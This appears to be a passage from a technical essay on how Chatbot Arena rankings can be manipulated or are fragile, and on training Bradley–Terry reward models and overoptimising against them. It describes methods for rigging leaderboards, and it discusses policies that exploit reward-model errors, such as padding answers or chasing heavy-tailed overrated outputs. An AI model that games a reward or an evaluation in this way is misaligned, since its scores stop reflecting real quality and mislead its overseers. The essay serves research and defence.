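Adding copies of C is strategic nomination. A wins one more comparison against C than B does, and each copy repeats that advantage. With two copies, A leads even though B still beats A head to head.

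The last row shows what Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting. On the extra prompts, A beats B 12–8, and A and B each beat C 14–6. The manipulator only chooses what to ask, so every vote can be honest.

### How far a model can climb

Fleisig and colleagues tested these manipulations on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes or prompts, about 10% of the total, and up to ten added copies of a model.

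| Manipulation | Largest gain in places | How typical it was |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | 20 | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
| Added models | 15 | Most gains were between 1 and 7 places |
| Chosen prompts | 15 | One model rose from 33rd to 18th on prompts in Hungarian |
| Added models and chosen prompts together | 45 | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

The 45-place gain is an extreme case, since 46 of the 55 models gained ten places or fewer from the same combination. Ranks also make small changes in score look large, because a model just below a cluster can pass many others with a modest rise in score. For votes and added models, the best predictor of a large gain was the number of models within 50 points above the one being raised. Models near the top were harder to move.

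Even when nobody cheats, a model's rank can depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models from the data, such as all the Claude models, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of random votes accounted for only part of this movement.

Moving a model up two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, far fewer than the headline gains required. Manipulating the same percentage of votes produced about the same gain when the researchers varied the dataset from a quarter of its size to double, so the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in line with the total. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. Its coding and search leaderboards were closer in size to the test data and would be easier to manipulate.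 These figures come from recorded votes and assume that the manipulator can recognise the anonymous models. The researchers did not try to manipulate Arena's live rankings.

Some changes in rank take far fewer votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million historical votes and found that a few hundred new ones could improve a model's rank. Any one model appeared in only about 1% of new contests, but votes on other pairs also helped, for the reason shown in the example. A few hundred votes are probably enough only when the next model up has an only slightly higher score.

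Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, needed roughly a thousand votes to manipulate the rankings in an offline copy of Arena without defences. They could also tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, so anonymity alone gave little protection. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast a user could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. The team worked with Arena's developers on further countermeasures and began adding CAPTCHA tests and logins. They estimated that the defences together made an attack substantially more expensive.

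These defences make it harder to cast false votes in bulk, but they do little against added models or chosen prompts, where the votes can be real people's honest opinions. For prompts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting them into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts would count as only one group. The protection depends on how the groups are chosen. When they sorted prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematical content instead of by language, a manipulator could still gain up to 14 places. They also propose a version of the model in which similar prompts and answers share evidence, so that repeating a narrow type of comparison has a diminishing effect, but this is so far only theoretical.

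### When two votes decide the top place

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody manipulates it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the leader.

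| Data | Results removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Arena votes that determined first place were both upsets, the kind of result that most influences the fit. In these votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, an OpenAI model ranked second, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing both votes moved it into first. GPT-5.1, a later model, judged both votes untypical of what users would prefer. A robust loss would have reduced their influence and might have changed the leader, but there is no evidence in the data that the new ranking would have been more accurate.

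The researchers think MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. But it also had only six models, so fewer pairs had close scores. They found elsewhere that the gap between two scores affects how easily their order changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of expert judges. Replacing people with AI judges made no consistent difference.

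These are worst cases, since someone has to search for the votes that matter most. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing 30 randomly chosen votes barely affected the overall ranking, but reversing three votes found by a targeted search of the same Arena data changed the leader. In a stricter test, the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, though in several datasets it was still possible within the limit of 5% of the votes.

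The top two models in that Arena data were therefore close to tied. The 57,477 votes covered 64 models, an average of about 1,800 votes per model, which gives a standard error of at least 8 points. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher on the study of dropped votes, said in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that if first place depends on two or three votes, users can't assume the leader will do consistently better in practice.

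### Weighting wins by rank

Fleisig and colleagues defend against added models with a variant of the Borda count. Under the ordinary rule, each place on a ballot earns one point more than the place below it. If a voter puts A first and B second, ten new models ranked between them add ten points to A's lead, and adding more models can increase it without limit. The variant, called the harmonic or Dowdall rule, gives 1/r points to the option in place r. A's lead then starts at 1 − ½ = 0.5 and can never exceed 1, however many models come between them.

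The Pacific island state of Kiribati uses the ordinary count for some elections, and political scientists have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination there. Nauru, another Pacific island state, uses the harmonic version, and the same tactics seem to have been far less effective there.

Arena's voters judge pairs and don't rank every model, so the rule needs adapting. Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by their head-to-head results. They then set a weight w = 1/rank for each model, multiply its wins by that weight, and fit the Bradley–Terry model as usual. Because the full weighting changes the ranking considerably, they blend it with the ordinary count:

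weight = (1 − β) + β / rank

At β = 0 every win counts as 1, and at β = 1 the weighting is purely harmonic. At β = 0.75, the blend the researchers prefer, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth as 0.325. The mean in the table is the best gain each model could get from added models, averaged over all models. The last column shows how many of the 1,485 model pairs have their order reversed by the weighting itself, calculated from the researchers' rank correlations.

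| β | Largest gain | Mean gain | Pairs reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

Weighting with β = 0.75 reduces the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the mean gain, from 2.74 to 2.81. The pure 1/rank rule makes the average model easier to promote than it would be with no defence. A blend of 0.5 may be the better compromise, since it lowers both the largest and the mean gain and disturbs the ranking less.

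The weighting also changes what the scores mean. If the top model beats the tenth in 70 votes out of 100, the weighted tally at β = 0.75 is 70 to 9.75, which looks like a win rate of 88%. The order may still be useful, but the gaps between scores no longer predict how often users will prefer one model to another. Weak models' wins over strong ones count for less, so an underrated newcomer has more trouble rising in the ranking. Because the weights come from the same votes as the scores, anyone who can shift the initial ranking can shift the weights too. The researchers have not yet tested the method against other kinds of manipulation.

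### Private tests and the best of many variants

A company can also gain by entering several near-copies of its own model, because it benefits from whichever one places highest. Even if the copies are equally good, random error will put one above the rest. Hays, Li and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 (*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, 2026). They assumed that the published scores were exactly right and that votes followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, assumptions that favour Arena. Companies still gained places by entering near-copies, and gained more on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, including those for coding and expert questions. Near-identical answers cause a related problem in the data for reward models.

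Private testing can have the same effect without any clones appearing on the public list. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a handful of companies test many unreleased variants and publish only the best result. They also criticised Arena for showing some companies' models more often than others' and for retiring models without notice. In one simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised a score by about 100 points.

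LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread instead of fitting the Bradley–Terry model to votes.

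A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants would be overrated by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, which is close to Arena's figure of 11. For the best of 20 to gain 100 points, the standard error would have to be about 54, which corresponds to only about 40 votes per variant. But 11 points can still move a model up several places in a crowded part of the ranking. If the old votes stay in the fit, 3,000 new votes only halve the excess.

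The calculation assumes that the variants are equally good. If they differ, the company can pick one that voters really prefer, and new votes will confirm the choice. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if voters' preferences match the quality that users need.

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard. Meta had customised this version to appeal to human judges, and it released a different one to the public. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site, and changed its rules.

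The two sides also disagreed about data. Arena shares some users' conversations with developers who test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112%, but LMArena pointed out that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. The result therefore suggests that the data can help a model do well on similar questions, but doesn't show how much its scores from live voters would rise. LMArena also disputed the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of its leaderboard. It put the share at 40.9%, counting models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download.

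The complaint about retired models has a statistical basis. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model could change the rankings of many others, so retiring one model can help or harm companies that had no part in the decision.

### Arena's safeguards in late 2026

Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants, with no fixed limit on the number. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a developer to withdraw an unreleased model before the test is complete, but nobody can stop a test of a public one. Developers can therefore still keep poor results for unreleased models private. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. With only 1,000 votes each, the top-scoring of 50 equally strong variants would be overrated by about 25 points.

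Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had said it planned to do this only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers any anonymous test but doesn't specify how many new votes are needed.

Arena now addresses the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer who wants a score for an early release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will make public, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

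Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several changes to how Arena handles votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it made its filters for poor-quality data and for answers that reveal a model's identity more consistent, which had little effect on the rankings. In May it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had already been talking to. To correct for these biases, Arena added a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit.

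Arena also reweights the votes, which it says keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. This addresses part of the complaint about unequal exposure, although models with more votes still have more precise scores. Reweighting doesn't address strategic nomination, because it corrects for how often models meet, not for which models are in the pool. Neither the policy nor the changelog mentions harmonic weighting or equal weights for different groups of prompts.

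Arena has published its ranking code and periodically releases a portion of its votes, so outside researchers can refit the rankings on the released data and look for votes that strongly affect them. They can't search the unreleased votes for signs of manipulation.

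## Reward models trained on comparisons

Arena has thousands of votes on every model it ranks, while most answers in a reward model's training data appear in only one comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) quantifies the difference. By 2024 Arena had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. Estimating a separate score for each of N items from random pairs takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 answers that is more than a million, but a typical reward-model dataset with that many answers has only 50,000 comparisons.

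### The loss and its gradient

Write r(x, y) for the score that the network gives to answer y for prompt x. A judge has chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice is σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Taking the logarithm, as in the maximum-likelihood fit, and reversing the sign, so that smaller is better, gives the loss for one comparison:

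L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 and rises to 3.05 when it trails by 3.

Training changes the parameters θ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which depends on the gradient:

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × [∇r(x, y_c) − ∇r(x, y_r)]

The factor 1 − σ(Δ), which measures how surprising the result is, scales the update as it does in Elo, but here the update changes the network's shared parameters instead of two players' ratings.

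### Two prompts and four answers

Suppose responses A and B answer a question about photosynthesis, while C and D answer one about income tax. Judges prefer A to B and C to D, but no one compares a response from one pair with a response from the other.

Now suppose that the score depends on two features of an answer. A correct answer gets 2 points, and every hundred words add half a point. (A real network learns thousands of features, none of them this tidy.)

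| Prompt | Answer | Correct | Words | Score | Score with 10 added for tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | A (chosen) | Yes | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Photosynthesis | B (rejected) | No | 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tax | C (chosen) | Yes | 300 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Tax | D (rejected) | Yes | 100 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Each chosen answer now scores higher than the rejected one, and the total loss is 0.51. The two features put all four answers on one scale and can also score new ones. A correct 600-word answer about photosynthesis would get 5 points, twice as many as A. But the only evidence for rewarding length is that a judge preferred C to D, perhaps because C was clearer. A policy trained on this score would learn to pad its answers, which is a simple case of overoptimisation.

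The last two columns have the same loss because the loss depends only on the gaps between scores, and adding 10 to both tax answers leaves their gap unchanged. In general, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if the constant is different for every prompt. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction, so the comparisons provide no evidence about how much weight it should get. A trained network's constants depend on its starting parameters and on how it happens to generalise.

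A reward score therefore means little by itself. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that their best Bradley–Terry reward model gave scores from about −35 to 5 on a standard test, and that an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. For the same reason, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises such models for lacking a reliable threshold for an acceptable answer.

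Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. It doesn't affect choosing the best of several answers to one prompt. In reinforcement learning, a constant added to every answer's score for a prompt has no effect on average, and it cancels exactly if the algorithm compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. But someone who discards all training examples scoring below 3 would keep both tax answers in the last column and discard A.

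### Ranking several answers at once

InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, was an early chat-style model trained on human comparisons. Its raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons.

Those 36 comparisons are far from independent, because they all come from one person's ranking and the eight between neighbouring answers determine the rest. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning details of the training answers that didn't help it judge new ones. Each of the nine answers could appear in eight separate updates, which was much like training on it eight times.

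The researchers instead kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch and averaged their losses:

L = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The network then reads each answer once and makes one update for the whole ranking. This saved computation, stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on new comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging also keeps prompts with many answers from dominating. Without it, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

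A longer ranking compares more answers to the same prompt, but it still doesn't compare answers to different prompts. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted all the scores by one constant so that answers written by its raters averaged zero. This sets the overall level of the scores but doesn't determine the separate constant that could be added to each prompt's scores.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose judgements they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other raters.

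### Using stated margins

If nearly everyone prefers one answer because the other has a spelling mistake, training with the plain loss gives the two answers very different scores, even though the difference between them is trivial. Some developers therefore also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters choose among four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". It subtracted a margin m from the score gap, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

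L = −log σ(Δ − m)

The chosen answer's score now has to exceed the rejected answer's by m before the loss falls to 0.69. Meta found that this improved accuracy, especially on pairs with a clear difference. The helpfulness model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, which is close to chance. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution, and it rescaled the scores before training the policy.

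Wang and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, moved the margin outside the logarithm. Their scaled loss uses m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

L = −m log σ(Δ)

This has the same effect as counting a "much better" judgement three times. The table shows how strongly each loss pulls the two scores apart in the judge's direction, using these values of m for both methods.

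| Lead of chosen answer | Judge's verdict | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 | Slightly better | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | Much better | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Wang and colleagues objected that the margin loss stays high when the model correctly favours a "much better" answer by only 1 point, which could drive the model away from a correct prediction. The third row gives little support for that explanation, because the margin loss and the scaled loss both pull in the right direction with nearly the same strength. They differ more in two other cases. When the lead is already 3, the margin loss still pulls hard, and when the model is badly wrong, the scaled loss pulls almost three times as hard as the margin loss.

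Sports ratings often cap the margin of victory because a coach can run up the score. In these comparisons, the margin is a rater's opinion, and the rating scale already caps it at 3. Giving strong preferences more weight also makes statistical sense, because raters are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are close. However, a mistaken "much better" does three times as much damage as a mistake with a margin of 1.

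Scaling also changes what the scores predict. If six raters slightly prefer one answer and four find the other much better, the weighted tally is 6 to 12. The second answer gets the higher score, although most raters preferred the first.

Developers have not settled on one version of the loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses and found that the plain one gave the best balance across types of task.

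### Comparisons against marks

A reward model can learn to predict the mark that a rater gave to a single answer, instead of learning from comparisons. This approach, called regression, usually minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual marks. Earlier studies had trouble comparing the two approaches because the datasets for each contained different prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers, with helpfulness marked from 0 to 4 and preferences given one of three strengths.

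Helpfulness marks and comparisons mostly agreed, but comparisons captured finer differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness mark, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer a higher reward, averaged over four categories.

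| Training method | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss did about equally well, and using one after the other worked best. The researchers concluded that the choice between marks and comparisons matters less than using all the information in the judgements, including the strength of each preference. Unlike comparisons between answers to one prompt, marks also put answers to different prompts on the same scale, so a 4 for a tax answer can be compared with a 2 for a biology answer.

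The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. For each method, the researchers tested up to four saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. They later learned that 42 of their training prompts partly overlapped with the test. Retraining without those prompts lowered the best score from 93.7 to 93.3, a larger change than the gap between regression and the scaled loss.

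### What sparse comparisons can teach a network

Sun and colleagues studied when a network can recover quality from so few comparisons. They assume that an embedding, a fixed list of d numbers, summarises each prompt and answer, and that true quality is a smooth function of those numbers. Under these assumptions, they prove that if training gets close enough to the best fit, a suitable network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss predicts preferences with an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons n grows.

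The guaranteed rate is slow. Leaving out logarithms and setting one technical constant to zero, the bound shrinks like

n^(−β/(β + d))

where β measures how smooth the quality function is. With β = 2 and an embedding of 10 numbers, doubling the data lowers the bound by 11%. With 2,000 numbers, a more realistic size for a language model, doubling lowers it by 0.07%. The theorem therefore shows that the method can work in principle, but it doesn't explain why reward models do well with tens of thousands of comparisons. Probably only a few combinations of those numbers matter for quality. The proof also treats the embedding as fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network.

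Converting a preference probability p into a score gap divides any error in p by roughly p(1 − p). This multiplies the error by 4 when raters are evenly split and by about 100 when 99% of them agree. Pairs with close scores therefore measure gaps best, although raters also find them hardest to judge.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to give the higher score to whichever of two answers is truly better, a property they call order consistency. By this standard, the model doesn't need accurate probabilities or score gaps, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true quality, such as its cube, would be enough.

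They also prove that a model matching the raters' choices closely enough will mostly recover the true order. But the proof requires at least 85% agreement, well above what InstructGPT's reward models reached.

If only the order of the answers matters, a simpler method is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer was chosen (labeled 1) or rejected (labeled 0), ignoring how the answers were paired. An answer's score is its predicted log-odds of winning. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees.

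When each prompt has one winner and one loser, the labels average one half for every prompt, whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. The classifier therefore centres every prompt on about the same score, much as Newman's prior gave separate groups of masters and beginners the same average. This means the classifier only appears to remove the unknown constant for each prompt, even though adding 10 to its scores would change its predictions.

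Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two public collections of prompts. Existing reward models labelled the comparisons in place of human raters, with error rates from 5% to 38%. They trained new reward models on up to 40,000 of these labels, used each new model to pick the best of 500 answers, and scored that answer with the existing reward model. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and their advantage grew as the labels got worse, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

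Sun, Shen and Ton also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which would supply links that the usual data lacks. In a plain-language summary, they compare the usual data to football players who have only ever played within their own cities. Comparisons across prompts substantially improved the results, above all when the answers to each prompt were similar. But the simulated raters already had a score for every answer, and people may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of income tax.

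All of these tests used a reward model to pick an answer, which requires only ranking the answers correctly. Some training methods also pick answers this way. *RAFT* (2023) fine-tunes a language model on its own highest-ranked answers, so it is unaffected by a constant shift in the scores and less sensitive to their scale.

Policy-gradient training instead samples answers from the policy and makes each one more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below average. Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often. The next table gives the push on each answer in the simplest case, where every answer has its own adjustable parameter.

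| Scores of A, B and C | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | +0.23 | +0.20 | −0.43 |
| 2, 0.1, 0 | +0.43 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | +0.0033 | 0 | −0.0033 |

The answers are in the same order in every row, so picking the best one always gives A. But training neither encourages nor discourages B in the first row, encourages it in the second and discourages it in the third. In the last row, training is a hundred times slower. Some algorithms divide the scores by their spread within each group of answers, which would make the last row match the first but would not remove the other differences.

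The size of the gaps between scores also matters when training penalizes moving far from the original policy, as it usually does. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that small gaps between rewards slow training, however accurate the reward model is. They measure these gaps by the variance of the reward among the answers that a policy is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as this variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer.

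Razin and colleagues also prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a reward model that orders every pair correctly than from one that gets almost every pair wrong. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy like the one in the table. Their experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between variance and speed. In some experiments, an imperfect reward model with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did.

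A reward model can work badly for a policy if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes, even if it clearly separates answers the policy hardly ever writes, such as gibberish. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another. Multiplying all the scores to widen the gaps doesn't solve this, since developers commonly normalise them.

Sun and colleagues' claim holds for selecting answers but doesn't extend to policy-gradient training, which they didn't test because it was too expensive.

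### Scalar and generative reward models

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which read an answer and output one number. A generative reward model first writes a critique of the answer, then gives a score or a verdict. People can inspect its reasons, but it is slower. Wang and colleagues estimate that a scalar score takes about as much computation as generating one token (a small unit of text), while a written comparison can take hundreds of tokens.

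In their matched experiments, a model trained to write out raters' reasons before choosing an answer scored 88.1 on RewardBench, below every model in the earlier table. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained to state only its choice. They cautioned that this result might not hold for a larger or more structured set of explanations.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained both types for its next dataset. For the scalar models, it kept the scaled loss and started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its first attempt at a generative model started from the same language model and failed. NVIDIA then switched to a model already trained to reason before answering and, following a method from DeepSeek, used reinforcement learning to train it to write critiques and scores.

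Neither scalar nor generative reward models are clearly more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for two of DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter reward models, one of each type, on four benchmarks. The scalar model scored higher on two and the generative model on the other two. The researchers also report an average that excludes RewardBench because of contaminated data, on which the scalar model scored 64.3 and the generative one 64.5.

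The same work proposes a compromise in which the reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. Training then raises the probability that the chosen answer is rated higher than the rejected one. Additional labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" tie the scale to absolute quality, which comparisons alone cannot do. For the 32-billion-parameter version, adding these labels changed the average score excluding RewardBench only from 68.5 to 68.9. A small change is to be expected on tests that compare answers to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change which answer scores higher.

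## What optimisation does to a learned score

A reward model can match raters' judgments well enough to rank answers and still be a bad training target, because the policy learns to write more of the answers that the reward model overrates. How much answer quality suffers depends on the kind of error in the scores.

### The best of a hundred answers

Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of that score. The chosen answer therefore has an expected quality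 of 1.77, compared with 2.51 if someone could see quality directly and choose the best answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent, normal and average zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

A higher score then always means higher expected quality, but only half of the expected gain in score is a gain in quality. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the expected score rises to 5.45 and the expected quality to 2.72. For quality to fall while the score rises, the error must have a heavier tail or depend on quality.

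### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The next table compares the normal error with a heavy-tailed one of the same variance (a rescaled Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Score of the answer | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
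| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an answer that scores 10 is worse on average than one that scores 2. About one answer in 4,500 scores above 10, almost always because of a huge error, since huge errors are much more common than very high quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, the expected quality of answers above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

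Developers usually try to limit such damage by penalising the policy for moving away from where it started. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting policy writes answer y with probability Q(y) and the trained one with probability P(y), then

KL = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

in units called nats. Making an answer common costs more if it used to be rare. Picking the best of n answers has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100.

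This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting policy writes answers overrated by t or more points with probability 1/t³. A new policy writes them with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 1 point or more, whatever the value of t, because each of these answers is overrated by at least t points. Its divergence from the starting policy is 0.37 nats for t = 10, 0.08 for t = 100 and 0.002 for t = 10,000. The policy can keep the extra reward while the penalty shrinks towards zero, even though nearly all its answers are no better than before. If the starting policy wrote the overrated answers with probability e^(−t) instead, the divergence would approach 1 nat as t grew.

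Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring input they found scored 2.24, but the chat model had a probability of about e^(−1340) of writing it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the chat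 model would be 13 nats, about the same as from picking the best of more than a million answers.

These tests found no clear heavy tail, but a light-tailed error can do the same damage if it depends on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is zero except for answers within one unit of average quality, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Only about one answer in a billion reaches a quality of 6, so a score of 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with an error of 5 to 7. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre answers, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why quality fell in earlier experiments at OpenAI.

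### Proxy and gold scores

Gao and colleagues ran those experiments. Tracking quality throughout training would have required too many human judgements, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose score served as the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised against these proxies. They could then compute both the gold score and the proxy score for any answer.

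The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best of n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

α sets the curve's initial climb and β sets how strongly it bends down. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the very start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

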